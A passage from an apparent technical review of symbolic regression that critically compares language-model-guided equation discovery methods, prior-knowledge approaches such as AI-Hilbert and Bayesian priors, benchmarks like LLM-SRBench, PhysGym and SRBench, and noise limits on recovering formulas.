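Pruning bias is the loss from excluding the best formula, estimation error comes from having limited data, and search error comes from stopping before PySR finds the best formula in the restricted space. A narrower plan tends to reduce estimation error and search error but increase pruning bias. The bound explains why a controller could help, but Xie and colleagues did not measure its terms, so it doesn't show that a controller does help.

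They compared the controller with four other settings:

- **Author:** the model writes up to 200 skeletons per round in place of PySR, and an optimiser fits their constants.
- **Decider:** PySR searches as before, but the model decides which formulas survive.
- **Full-stack:** the model runs most of the search, using either LLM-SR or DrSR, a related program with more reasoning steps for each formula.
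- **No model:** PySR runs alone.

The main test used 74 Feynman equations, with at most 500 rows of data for each. Accuracy here is the share of test predictions within 10% of the true value. The table gives means and standard deviations across the equations:

| Setting | Accuracy | NMSE | Mean tokens per equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 0.958 ± 0.165 | 0.034 ± 0.023 | 91,273 |
| Decider | 0.952 ± 0.183 | 0.030 ± 0.135 | 102,527 |
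| No model (PySR) | 0.922 ± 0.237 | 0.104 ± 0.170 | none |
| Author | 0.892 ± 0.259 | 0.387 ± 2.050 | 449,627 |
| Full-stack (LLM-SR) | 0.892 ± 0.270 | 0.051 ± 0.028 | 2,208,135 |
| Full-stack (DrSR) | 0.665 ± 0.385 | 0.169 ± 0.068 | 2,835,147 |

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost of running it. The controller used 4.1% as many tokens as LLM-SR and 3.2% as many as DrSR.

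The second test used seven harder problems, including the four from the original LLM-SR tests. Accuracy has the same meaning here:

| Problem | Controller | Decider | No model | Author | LLM-SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Interference of light, rearranged | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Quantum oscillator, rearranged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
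| Oscillator 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oscillator 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Stress–strain | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Bacterial growth | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that language models should guide where to search and numerical rules should choose the formulas. They argue that models that write formulas do well on familiar forms, such as the reaction rate and the first oscillator, because they have memorized them. They say the same models fail on unusual forms, such as bacterial growth and stress–strain, because they force the data into familiar templates.

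### Does the comparison support this conclusion?

The controller did well in both tests, but the evidence for the general rule is weak.

Only the decider setting tests whether numerical rules should make the final choice. On the Feynman equations, its accuracy was almost the same as the controller's, and its average NMSE was slightly lower. It also matched or beat the controller on five of the seven harder problems. The main evidence against it is its result on the second oscillator. Xie and colleagues say that the controller varied less between runs, but the standard deviations in their table measure variation between equations, not between runs.

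The comparison with PySR alone doesn't fairly test the model's advice either. PySR alone ran once, for 200 iterations, with a single population of 128 formulas. The controller could run PySR up to ten times, for 100 to 500 iterations each. Even with this advantage, the controller's lead of 0.036 in accuracy is only about one standard error if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples. An equation-by-equation comparison might be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't give one.

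There also seem to be errors in the Feynman data. One of the equations is friction, μ·N, but several methods fitted it perfectly with the formula μ, which is only possible if N was always 1. In another case, the true law is

mom·√(Bx² + By² + Bz²)

and the controller's perfect fit was √(mom² + Bx² + 1). The column labelled "mom" must therefore have contained one of the field components. Fixing inputs at 1 makes the equations shorter and easier to search for. Wrong labels are worse for this study in particular, because they mislead any model that relies on variable names, and the settings where the model writes formulas probably rely on them most.

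The token savings partly reflect when each program stops. On the friction problem, where the answer was just the input column, LLM-SR used 1.4 million tokens because it had no rule for stopping early and kept generating formulas. The controller stopped after 14,083. Some of the counts are also suspect. The detailed results list the controller at exactly 114,389 tokens on at least five equations, and the decider at exactly 6,890,288 on at least seven. Those seven alone would raise the decider's average above 650,000, over six times the figure in the table. The controller probably still needs far fewer tokens than LLM-SR, because a search plan is much shorter than thousands of Python functions.

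The explanation about familiar and unusual forms is the least convincing part. The developers of LLM-SR invented both oscillators specifically to differ from well-known ones, yet LLM-SR and DrSR fitted both almost perfectly. On the first, the true acceleration is

0.8·sin x − 0.5v³ − 0.2x³ − 0.5xv − x·cos x

The author setting returned roughly

−0.2x + 0.15x³ − 0.5v³ − 0.5xv

The first two terms of this formula are close to what you get by replacing the sine and cosine with the first terms of their power series, which is accurate for small x. The formula is not a remembered law. The controller returned almost the same formula. Both have the wrong form but score as near-perfect on the accuracy measure.

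The failures don't fit the explanation any better. The stress–strain formula that Xie and colleagues list is a standard engineering model, and the data are real measurements that need not follow it exactly. Every setting, including the controller, did badly on bacterial growth. LLM-SR's NMSE there was 1.08, although it reached 0.021 in the original tests with the much older GPT-3.5, on test data from the training range. The cause is more likely something about the new run, such as the smaller table, than the model's role.

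Xie and colleagues also applied the controller to real data on battery lifetimes, with 41 batteries for fitting and 40 for the final test. It returned a short formula based on how much a battery's discharge curve shifted between cycles 10 and 100. This formula explained 83% of the variance in the logarithm of lifetime, but the author setting produced an even simpler one in the same variable, with a slightly lower test NMSE (0.153 instead of 0.169).

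The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that letting a language model configure PySR can work about as well as letting it write the formulas, and costs much less. To show that the advice itself improves the search, Xie and colleagues would need to give PySR the same total search time, correct the data and repeat every run with several seeds.

### Optimising the instructions around the model

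How well a role works also depends on how the program carries it out. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published HarnessSR, which automatically improves the "harness" around a language model, meaning its instructions, its worked examples and the order of its calls. It doesn't change the language model or the underlying search algorithm. In the main version, the model configures PySR, much as in the controller role.

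A harness can contain up to five roles. A planner chooses PySR's variables, operators and restrictions, and can suggest formulas to start from. An analyst examines the data first, a diagnoser looks for faults in the results, a repairer revises the plan, and a synthesiser combines findings from parallel searches. HarnessSR optimises this arrangement in three stages, using 160 practice problems:

| Stage | What HarnessSR does | Problems solved afterwards |
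|---|---|---|
| Start | Uses the initial instructions with one search branch | 5% |
| 1 | Tests instructions and examples for each role, and keeps the best three sets | 28% |
| 2 | Searches for good combinations of roles, branches, rounds and instructions | 43% |
| 3 | Uses a language model to diagnose failures and rewrite the instructions | 65% |

The right-hand column gives results on the 129 test problems with invented terms, all using the same language model. PySR alone solved 33% of them, so it did much worse with the initial harness than with no advice. Some of that gap may come from different PySR settings, but it is consistent with pruning bias, where an overly narrow plan prevents PySR from reaching a formula it would otherwise find.

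With two other language models, the finished harness solved 57% and 61% of the problems. With the model in the table, it needed 23 model calls and under four minutes per problem, while SR-Scientist needed 370 calls and over an hour to solve 47%. These figures exclude optimisation, which took 4,728 practice runs, fewer than the 15,360 runs in Xia and colleagues' reinforcement learning, which produced a lower score with the same starting model.

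The harness beats PySR alone partly because it searches more. The baseline was a single PySR run of about 13 seconds, while the harness could call PySR up to 24 times. Xia and colleagues also generated the practice problems using the benchmark's own recipe, so the harness could learn which kinds of terms were likely. It might help less with a simulator whose equations look different from the benchmark's.

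Most of the solutions were also good approximations rather than exact recoveries. When Li and colleagues used a language model to check whether the formulas were equivalent to the true ones, HarnessSR's success rate fell to between 10% and 13%. SR-Scientist recovered 7% to 9% exactly, and PySR recovered 5%.

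## What prior knowledge adds, and when it misleads

Prior knowledge can enter a search in other ways besides a search plan. Some knowledge rules out formulas, some makes them less probable, and a language model's memory influences which formulas a program tries. When the knowledge is wrong, whether more data can correct the error depends on how the knowledge entered the search.

### Constraints that exclude formulas

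A hard constraint removes every formula that breaks a rule. These rules often come from units, but not in the running example, where the units of k are unknown.

Suppose the user does know that swapping the two masses leaves the force unchanged. Nearly all formulas with this symmetry contain the two masses equally often, and only about a quarter of the 3.7 million expressions the same size as the true law do. Requiring the force to fall with distance would remove more. But Newton's law and the rival formula with r + 2 satisfy both rules, so the rules narrow the search without determining which formula is correct.

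A stronger rule could settle it, such as requiring the force to be proportional to each mass and to change by the same factor whenever the distance doubles. Only equations of the form c·m1·m2/r^a satisfy this rule, so the program just has to find c and a. However, if the simulator also adds a small constant background force, the rule excludes the true law, and the program can't recover it however much data it has.

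Constraints are most useful when measurements are scarce. *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) fitted old measurements of how much methane sticks to mica at different pressures. The accepted model is Langmuir's equation, in which the amount levels off as the pressure rises. One formula from the search had about a third of the error of Langmuir's equation, but it satisfied only two of the paper's five rules about monotonicity and limits, while Langmuir's equation satisfied all five. At very low pressures, the formula gives a negative amount of gas.

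### Axioms and proofs

Axioms can rule out formulas that no simple rule about shape would exclude. The program AI-Descartes runs a symbolic regression search, then uses an automated theorem prover to check whether each candidate formula follows from a list of axioms. If a formula doesn't follow, the program estimates how far it is from one that does.

Cornelio and colleagues tested this on Kepler's third law, using the masses, separations and orbital periods of binary stars. The most accurate of the three candidates was a long formula with an error of 0.0023. A much shorter one had an error of 0.0058:

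p = √(d³ / (0.9967·m1 + m2))

Here p is the period and d is the separation, in scaled units. AI-Descartes compared the candidates with the axioms' predictions over ranges ten times wider than those of the data. Only the short formula depended correctly on both masses and the separation.

This method assumes that the axioms are complete and correct. Its axioms for Kepler's law include Newton's inverse-square law. If a simulator used the running example's force instead, the period of a circular orbit would grow as d^1.25, not d^1.5. AI-Descartes would then classify the correct formula as inconsistent with the theory, however well it fitted the data.

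AI-Hilbert can tolerate some wrong axioms. Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, write the unknown law as a polynomial q that equals zero, and minimise

Σ|q(xᵢ)| + λ·d(q)

The sum measures how badly q fits the data points xᵢ. The term d(q) is the distance from q to the nearest polynomial that the axioms imply, and λ sets how much weight the axioms get. When the axioms are equations, a law follows from them if it is a sum of the axioms, each multiplied by some polynomial. The program returns those multipliers, which serve as a proof.

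In one test, Cory-Wright and colleagues gave AI-Hilbert five correct axioms for Kepler's law and one false formula, and let it use at most five of the six. Given measurements of four binary stars, it recovered the law. It also rejected a false axiom about the speed of light when deriving relativistic time dilation, but in that test they had required it to exclude one of two particular axioms.

AI-Hilbert can derive a law without any data if it has a complete set of correct axioms. With one axiom missing, it needed 46 noise-free data points to recover Kepler's law, nearly two-thirds of the 71 it needed with no axioms.

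AI-Hilbert can express only polynomial laws. The running example qualifies, because squaring it gives F²·r³ = k²·m1²·m2². An exponent of 1.37 on r would need the term F^100·r^137, which is far too large for the program to handle. Cory-Wright and colleagues could not run problems with more than 15 variables and proofs of degree 20 or higher.

### A probability for every formula

Instead of excluding formulas, the Bayesian machine scientist gives each one a prior probability and updates it using the data. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, show that the probability of a formula f given the data D is proportional to exp(−ℒ), where

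ℒ = −ln p(D | f, best constants) + ((K + 1)/2)·ln N − ln p(f)

The first term measures the misfit. In the second, K is the number of constants in the formula, N is the number of rows, and the extra 1 accounts for the unknown noise level. The last term is the prior. ℒ is called the description length because it is the length of the shortest message that could transmit the formula and then the data. The best formula has the smallest ℒ, so choosing one from a Pareto front doesn't require a separate rule.

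The prior depends on how often each operator o appears in the formula, written nₒ:

p(f) = exp[−Σₒ(αₒ·nₒ + βₒ·nₒ²)]

The numbers αₒ and βₒ come from a collection of published formulas. According to *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023), the collection contained 4,080 expressions from Wikipedia's list of scientific equations named after people. That paper replaces the prior based on this collection with one designed for adsorption, the process by which gas sticks to a surface.

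The equation for ℒ also shows how much data it takes to correct a mistaken belief. Suppose the true law is a power law with a free exponent, but the prior makes Newton's inverse-square form a million times more probable. This adds ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, to the true law's description length. When the distances range from 1 to 4, Newton's form has about ten times the squared error of the true law, so each row of data reduces the gap by about 1.2. Roughly 13 rows overcome both the prior and the penalty for the extra constant. If the distances only range from 2 to 2.2, the two forms are hard to tell apart through 5% noise, and it takes about 460 rows. If a hard constraint excludes the true form, its prior probability is zero, and no amount of data is enough.

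The machine scientist's actual prior would not favour Newton's law this much. If a square counts as an ordinary power, r² and r^1.5 use the same operators and have the same prior probability. The prior also ignores how the operators it counts are arranged, so a sine inside a sine gets the same prior probability as two separate sines. *Priors For Symbolic Regression* (2023) addresses this with a simple language model of formulas that accounts for which operators appear next to each other.

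Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compared the machine scientist with PySR on data from a straight line. Both found the line when there was little noise. At high noise, PySR's default settings produced badly overfitted formulas, while the machine scientist sometimes chose a formula that was too simple, though the formula's error was small compared with the noise. A straight line is easy to find for any method that favours simplicity, so this test is weak evidence of how well either method recovers longer laws.

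### LLM-SRBench: making recall insufficient

A language model's memory acts like an unwritten prior. If the inputs are called m1, m2 and r and the output is a force, the model will probably propose r² first. If the simulator uses a different exponent, this misleads the search unless the program makes the exponent adjustable.

The speed of the search is another sign that language models recall the Feynman equations. *LLM-SR* reached a low error on them within very few iterations, often in the first, but took longer on newly invented problems. Shojaee and colleagues built LLM-SRBench so that such recall alone would not be enough. Besides the 111 rearranged Feynman equations, it has 128 synthetic problems (129 in the version that later papers use) from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science.

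To make a synthetic problem, Shojaee and colleagues asked GPT-4o for terms that commonly appear in a particular kind of equation, and for new ones. For the rate of a chemical reaction, a common term is −k·A, where A is the concentration, and a new one is k·A²/(1 + β·A⁴). They combined both types of term and checked that a numerical solver could solve the resulting equation. GPT-4o then judged whether the problem was new, and two experts judged whether it was plausible. The system being tested still receives the names and meanings of the variables, so it can use scientific knowledge to guess part of the equation.

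Without any data, three language models recovered 2% to 7% of the rearranged equations and almost none of the synthetic ones. The score on the rearranged set is low partly because the set was built to exclude problems that a model could solve without data.

With data, the best reported scores in 2025 were 31.5% on the rearranged equations and 28.1% on the synthetic materials science problems. Across all four fields, the best combination was LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini, which scored about 13.5%.

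KeplerAgent later reached 42% on the rearranged equations in the best of three runs. Progress in exact recovery is harder to assess on the synthetic problems. Li and colleagues report a best result of 12.7% for HarnessSR, which is hard to compare with the higher 2025 figure because they used different language models to solve the problems and judge the answers. In their tests, LLM-SR scored only about 5%. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 as the judge and found single-digit scores for every method it tested. It also had to instruct the judge not to change the constants in the true equation, a mistake found in the judging logs.

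Predictive accuracy has improved more clearly. Using two small models, *L2G-SR* (2026) reports better numerical results than earlier language-model methods on the rearranged equations and in all four synthetic fields. However, the strongest result on the synthetic problems comes from a program that uses no language model.

### A search that ignores what the variables mean

That program is a control experiment from *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether the synthetic problems require scientific knowledge or only a good set of mathematical terms. The program uses a fixed library of 10 to 60 terms, depending on the number of variables. The terms are built from standard operators and include powers, exponentials, logarithms, sines and a few products. The search starts with the plain variables and adds up to five terms, one at a time. At each step,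 it tries every term in the library, refits all the constants and keeps the term that reduces the error most.

They then ran the same search with terms from a language model. One version gave the model the real variable names and a description of the field. The other gave it names like x₁ and x₂ and no description. Both included numerical features of the data. The table gives averages over four runs on all 129 problems. A problem counts as accurately predicted if the formula's output is within 1% of the true value at more than 95% of the test points.

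| Source of terms | Accurately predicted | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Language model, real names | 49.8% | 8.1% |
| Language model, anonymous names | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Fixed library and language model, real names | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Fixed library and language model, anonymous names | 77.7% | 20.2% |
| Polynomial terms only | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| Polynomial terms and language model, real names | 58.1% | 10.1% |
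| Polynomial terms and language model, anonymous names | 49.8% | 5.0% |

With real names, the language model's terms gave the right form three times as often, so scientific context helps on equations that no textbook contains. But adding the model's terms to the full library made almost no difference, because the library already had nearly everything the model could contribute.

The model helped a lot when the library contained only polynomials. Adding its terms raised the share of accurate predictions by 31 percentage points when the variables had their real names and by 22 points when they had anonymous ones, so most of the benefit didn't depend on knowing what the variables meant. The model mainly supplied exponentials, sines and other standard functions, which a person could quickly add to the library.

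These results don't show that prior knowledge is unnecessary. The list of operators is itself prior knowledge, and building a formula by adding terms suits a benchmark whose equations people made by combining terms. The rule for scoring whether a formula has the right form also lets the judge set the coefficients of unnecessary terms to zero, which helps a method that returns long sums. The language model proposed its terms only once, without seeing how well they worked, while programs such as SR-Scientist revise their proposals many times.

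Yao and colleagues conclude that a high score on these problems shows that a program can recover equations it has not seen before, but doesn't show that a language model's scientific knowledge was responsible. The evidence supports this limited conclusion.

### PhysGym: the same problem with less information

LLM-SRBench gives every method a fixed table. In PhysGym, the solver runs its own experiments, and the benchmark varies how much it knows beforehand. Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) turned 97 physics problems into small simulators. A language model chooses input values, sees the outputs and proposes an equation, with a budget of 100 experiments per problem. Each problem comes in four versions:

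- **Level 1** includes the full description of the physical situation, the meaning of each variable and its usual symbol.
- **Level 2** removes the description of the situation.
- **Level 3** also removes the meanings of the variables.
- **Level 4** also replaces the symbols with anonymous names.

The hidden equation is the same at every level. The table shows the share of problems that each model solved:

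| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 49% | 36% | 31% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 63% | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 21% | 22% | 12% |

These models are now old, and the comparison between them is uneven because Chen and colleagues allowed Claude 5,000 tokens and the other two 50,000, and ran only the other two as reasoning models. The change from level to level within each model is more informative than the differences between models.

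Gemini and o4-mini lost more than half of their successes between level 1 and level 4. Removing the description caused the largest drop, with Gemini solving 16 fewer problems and o4-mini 21 fewer. Hiding the symbols reduced their totals by only five and four more, respectively. At level 1, a solver can in principle derive the equation from the description without running an experiment. Some of the successes may therefore have been lost because the models could no longer derive the equation, rather than because they failed to recall it.

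Prior knowledge mattered most on problems with many variables. When there were ten or more, Gemini and o4-mini succeeded only at level 1. Both also ran more experiments when given less information. In successful runs, Gemini's average rose from 11 experiments at level 1 to 21 at level 4, and o4-mini's rose from 7 to 20. These averages come from different sets of solved problems, so they don't show exactly how many extra experiments the missing information led to.

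Chen and colleagues also found some problems that a model solved with less information but failed with more. They see this as a sign that models don't use prior knowledge consistently. The extra information may have misled the model, but chance could produce the same pattern, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeated runs at each level of information would distinguish the two explanations.

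### The dispute over recall

Researchers disagree about whether a program should get credit for using remembered science. Those in favour argue that scientists work this way too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that many formulas can fit a small or noisy data set, but only a few are compatible with established theory. Cory-Wright and colleagues add that ignoring the existing literature makes a method search a larger space than necessary and often propose laws that make no scientific sense. *A-SR* (2026) describes a symbolic regression system whose language-model agents deliberately use the model's scientific knowledge to propose formulas.

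Shojaee and colleagues object that if a model can reproduce a memorized answer from the variable names, its score doesn't show that it can discover anything from data. The review *Automating the practice of science* says that most computational methods for discovering models have only rediscovered existing knowledge, with a few possible exceptions in plasma physics and human decision-making.

These positions are compatible because one is about how to find a law and the other is about what a test score means. A user who wants the equation inside a simulator should use any reliable knowledge available. Someone who wants to know whether the same program would work on an unfamiliar simulator needs a test that the program can't pass by recall.

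The best evidence that prior knowledge helps is that AI-Hilbert needed less data when given it, and that language models did better with real variable names in tests by Yao and colleagues. The complete formulas in those tests were new, so the benefit of real names could not have come from reciting them. But that benefit disappeared once the search had a good library, so real names helped the language model without improving the best available method.

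The measurement claim can be tested by removing the data, the variable names or the language model. Models without data solved very few of LLM-SRBench's problems, which supports the claim. However, a search with no scientific knowledge matched or beat the language models, which weakens it. The benchmark's rearranged equations also protect less well against recall than its synthetic ones. Both *A-SR* and Li and colleagues warn that the rearranged equations may contain recognisable pieces of the originals, and Li and colleagues leave them out of their tests for this reason.

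But the knowledge that LLM-SRBench and PhysGym provide is correct. The familiar terms in LLM-SRBench's synthetic equations are part of the answer, and PhysGym's descriptions match its simulators. These benchmarks can therefore measure how much correct information helps, but not how well a program recovers when a remembered law is wrong. Measuring recovery requires altered laws, like those in the running example and NewtonBench.

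## What a fixed table of data cannot settle

A program can return the wrong formula even if all its prior knowledge is correct. This happens either because its search missed the right formula or because a wrong formula fits the table as well as the right one does. A longer search or a better list of operators can fix the first problem but not the second.

### Scoring the true formula on the same table

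When the true formula is known, as on a benchmark, we can tell the two failures apart by fitting its constants to the same table and scoring it by the same rule as the program's answer. If the true formula scores better, the search failed, because a better formula existed and the program didn't return it. If the program's answer scores better, the data are at fault, and more searching would not make the true formula score best.

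The score has to balance accuracy against complexity, as the description length from the previous section does. For Gaussian noise, the misfit term of the description length is (N/2)·ln(MSE) plus a constant, where N is the number of rows and MSE is the mean squared error.

The PySR search without a power operator returned an imitation of the running example with r·(r + 1.7) in the denominator. The imitation had a loss of 0.0053, and the true law has a loss of 0.0048. Both have two constants, so on 200 rows the true law's description length is shorter by 100·ln(0.0053/0.0048), or about 10, before counting the prior. That makes the true law roughly 20,000 times as probable, so this was a search failure caused by the list of operators. On 20 rows the expected difference is only about 1, and the noise in a particular table could easily reverse it.

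If the true formula beats the one a program returned, that doesn't prove the data are sufficient to identify it, because an untried formula might beat both. Stronger evidence comes from another program finding the true formula in the same table. PySR missed a few of 40 Feynman equations when the tables were small. Kahlmeyer and colleagues also ran UDFS, a program that lists short formulas systematically, on the same 40 equations, and it recovered all of them at every table size. The small tables therefore held enough information, and PySR's misses were search failures.

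The 2025 revision of SRBench gives similar evidence. Aldeia and colleagues scored the accepted scientific laws on the same data as the programs' answers. Almost all the laws would have stayed on the Pareto front, because no program found a formula that was both simpler and more accurate. Yet only one program recovered a law. This suggests that the searches missed the laws, although a selection rule might not pick a law even if it were on the front. In EmpiricalBench, PySR had already found seven of these laws in unstandardised versions of the same data.

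### How much noise hides the true formula

In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) asked when noise makes it impossible to recover a formula. They generated tables from a known formula, added Gaussian noise, and used the Bayesian machine scientist to sample many competing formulas. They called the true formula learnable from a table if no sampled formula had a shorter description length.

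One test used a formula in two variables, with 40 tables of 100 rows at each noise level. At low noise, the true formula ranked first on every table. When the standard deviation of the noise reached about 0.6, in the units of the output, wrong formulas began to rank first on some tables. Above 2, they ranked first on nearly all of them. With larger tables, this transition occurred at higher noise.

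The derivation compares the true formula with the simplest possible rival, a constant. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, and let δ² be the average squared gap between the constant and the true outputs. The true formula's errors come only from noise, while the constant's errors also include the gap. With K again the number of constants in the true formula, and leaving out the terms they share, the two description lengths are

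ℒ(true) = (N/2)·ln(s²) + ((K + 1)/2)·ln N − ln p(true)

ℒ(constant) = (N/2)·ln(s² + δ²) + ln N − ln p(constant)

Setting them equal and solving for s gives the noise level at which the constant draws level. For large tables it is approximately

s ≈ √( δ²·N / (2Δ + (K − 1)·ln N) )

where Δ = ln[p(constant)/p(true)] measures how much simpler the constant looks in advance. The threshold grows roughly as the square root of the number of rows, so enough rows can overcome any finite amount of noise.

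This is an upper bound, because some other rival may overtake the true formula before the constant does. In the running example, suppose that the noise has the same size everywhere, the table has 100 rows, and Δ is 10. A constant then beats the true law once the noise is about 1.9 times the spread (standard deviation) of the true forces. But Newton's inverse-square form leaves only 4.5% of the variance unexplained and needs one constant fewer than the true law. If the two have equal prior probability, Newton's form wins by the same calculation once the noise is about equal to the spread. The example's 5% noise is about 0.07 times the spread, so a program that misses the law at that level probably has a search problem.

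In the tests by Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues, the bound came close to the actual transition. They conclude that no method can identify the true formula beyond the transition, but this applies to methods that have only the data and the same prior. Someone with reliable knowledge of the system could still identify the formula. Both formulas in their main tests also came from the machine scientist's prior, and this favours that program.

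Predictive error does not reveal when noise has made the true formula unlearnable. The best-scoring formula predicted new outputs as accurately as the noise allowed both at low noise, where it was the true formula, and at high noise, where the noise swamped the difference between a wrong formula and the true one. Its predictions were worse than necessary only around the transition from learnable to unlearnable. For differential equations, the relevant noise is often that in the estimated derivatives, which can be much larger than the noise in the recorded states.

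### Inputs that make different formulas agree

More rows can overcome noise only if δ² is above zero, and δ² depends on which inputs the table contains. If a rival formula agrees with the true one at every sampled input, δ² is zero, and more rows from the same inputs won't distinguish the two.

**Narrow ranges.** Matsubara and colleagues point out that when data cover a narrow range, the Lorentz transformation of special relativity can be indistinguishable from the older Galilean one. The two differ by the factor 1/√(1 − u²/c²), where u is the speed of the moving observer and c is the speed of light. At 30 km/s, about the speed of the Earth around the Sun, the factor differs from 1 by five parts in a billion. With 1% noise, it would take about four trillion rows even to reduce the uncertainty to the size of this difference. At half the speed of light, the difference is 15%, and one row would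 be enough to detect it. The running example had a milder version of this problem, where distances from 2 to 2.2 made Newton's law much harder to reject.

The range of the data can also cause a search to fail. Kahlmeyer and colleagues gave three pre-trained networks 100 points from the function x², then shifted the points away from the range on which each network had trained. The networks then recovered the formula far less often, though the points still described a parabola. Programs that search by gradually improving the fit are also sensitive to the range, because it determines which wrong formulas fit well during the search.

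**Correlated inputs.** BACON avoided correlated inputs by holding all but two variables constant. As Kramer and colleagues explain, later programs also accept observational data, where nobody controls the inputs. Suppose that m2 is exactly twice m1 in every row of the running example. Then k·m1·m2 and 2k·m1² are always equal, so no fit can show whether the second mass matters. If the ratio instead varies by about 1% from row to row, the formulas differ by about 1%, against noise of 5%. Each row then adds only 0.01²/(2·0.05²), or 0.02, to the true formula's lead, so a lead of 10 takes about 500 rows, compared with a handful if the masses varied independently.

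A table cannot show how a simulator behaves in regions nobody sampled. Molecular simulators, for example, often set forces to zero beyond a cutoff distance to save computing time. If the running example had a cutoff at r = 10, a table covering distances from 1 to 4 would be the same with or without it. The formula without the cutoff is shorter, so it would score better than the true one.

### SRBench from 2021 to 2026

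SRBench is the best-known comparison of programs on fixed tables. Its 2021 edition, *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, tested 14 symbolic regression methods and seven other machine-learning methods on 252 problems. Some were real data sets with no known equation. The others had known answers, and included the Feynman equations and the 14 Strogatz problems, which are built from systems of differential equations.

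For problems with known answers, SRBench counted a formula as correct if it differed from the true one only by an additive constant or a constant factor. This rule ignores harmless rounding errors, but it would also accept the running example's law with a spurious constant background force added.

AI Feynman recovered 55.8% of the Feynman equations exactly from noise-free data, the highest rate of any method tested. Operon, the genetic programming system that did poorly on EmpiricalBench, predicted more accurately than AI Feynman but recovered fewer formulas. PySR was not in the test. These results are now mostly of historical interest, and the SRBench website advises researchers to use the 2025 edition instead.

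In later tests on the same problems, reported in *EditSR* (2026), Operon and AI Feynman recovered many formulas without noise but lost more of them than other methods did as noise increased.

Operon's decline was mostly due to the program rather than the data. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) measured how often programs predicted the Strogatz outputs accurately, a looser standard than exact recovery. With 10% noise, Operon's success rate fell from 86.4% to 5.0%, while the paper's own pre-trained network still reached 65.0%. The noisy tables therefore held enough information for a program with a suitable prior to make many accurate predictions. On the Feynman problems, Operon's formulas grew from 70 to 89 nodes as noise increased, which suggests that it was fitting the noise.

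The 2025 revision cut the benchmark to 24 data sets, half of them scientific and half general, and increased the number of methods to 25, including PySR and Operon but not AI Feynman. Aldeia and colleagues tuned most methods for up to six hours before each run. No method did best on every data set. The revision reflects complaints that a single average over hundreds of problems hid what each method was good at. *SRBench++* had already tested noise, irrelevant inputs and extrapolation separately.

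PySR and Operon change places from test to test:

| Test | Measure | PySR | Operon | AI Feynman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsubara and colleagues, 120 Feynman equations with realistic inputs | Exact recovery | 27% | not tested | 9% |
| Song and colleagues, 120 Feynman equations | Exact recovery | 48% | not listed here | 53% |
| Aldeia and colleagues, 12 scientific data sets | Laws recovered | 0 | 0 | not tested |
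| *SRCO*, 120 Feynman equations | Exact recovery | 36% | 40% | not tested |
| ERBench, 1,000 secret formulas | Exact recovery | 29% | 0% | not tested |
| *SymbolicArena*, 50 mixed problems | Similarity to the true formula, out of 100 | 45 | 25 | not tested |

*SRCO* (2026) ranks Operon slightly ahead, but in ERBench Operon recovers no formulas. ERBench required formulas to agree with the true ones on inputs from −100 to 100. A formula with a small leftover term that hardly affects the fit would fail that check, which may explain part of the difference. One row in this table is not enough evidence to choose between the two programs.

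The last row comes from *SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 programs on 50 problems chosen to represent a pool of 664, with three hours per run. Its similarity score isn't a recovery rate, because it gives full marks for an equivalent formula and up to half marks for a partial match. On one problem, PySR found the true formula plus a constant of about 0.00000001. SRBench's rule would have accepted this, but the language model used as the judge classed the formulas as not equivalent, so PySR received only 49 out of 100.

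Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with noise in the outputs. With 1% noise, PySR's similarity score fell from 45 to 31. DSO, a version of the program DSR, kept its score of 43 even with 5% noise, so much of PySR's loss was probably a failure of search or selection. Structure searches can be just as sensitive to noise. With part of its search turned off, Ibata and colleagues' program recovered all 120 Feynman equations without noise, but only 103 when the noise was 0.1% of the outputs' spread.

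### What realistic inputs change

Most of these tests use the Feynman data's narrow, artificial input ranges. Such ranges tend to make every part of a formula matter about equally, so a program rarely has to detect a small term next to a large one. Matsubara and colleagues rebuilt the data sets as SRSD, which typically spreads each variable evenly on a logarithmic scale over a hundredfold range. PySR recovered 60% of SRSD's easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones.

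SRSD is still easier than many real tables. When Matsubara and colleagues had no particular experiment to base a range on, they chose one in which the physical effect would be visible. A user with an unknown simulator can't choose ranges this way. Tests in specialised fields also suggest that general benchmarks are a poor guide to performance there. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) cites a comparison of 12 methods on 28 cosmology data sets, in which most of the methods performed poorly.

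The version of SRSD with irrelevant columns shows that accuracy can mislead. On the easy problems, adding these columns raised the share that DSR predicted accurately from 63% to 77%, but the share it recovered exactly fell from 47% to 10%. Nearly half of its accurate formulas for these problems used at least one irrelevant column. PySR also used irrelevant columns in most of its answers, but none of those answers met the accuracy threshold, so users could have seen that they were unreliable. The columns were independent random numbers, which makes them easier to rule out than the correlated inputs above.

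### Why a good fit says little outside the table

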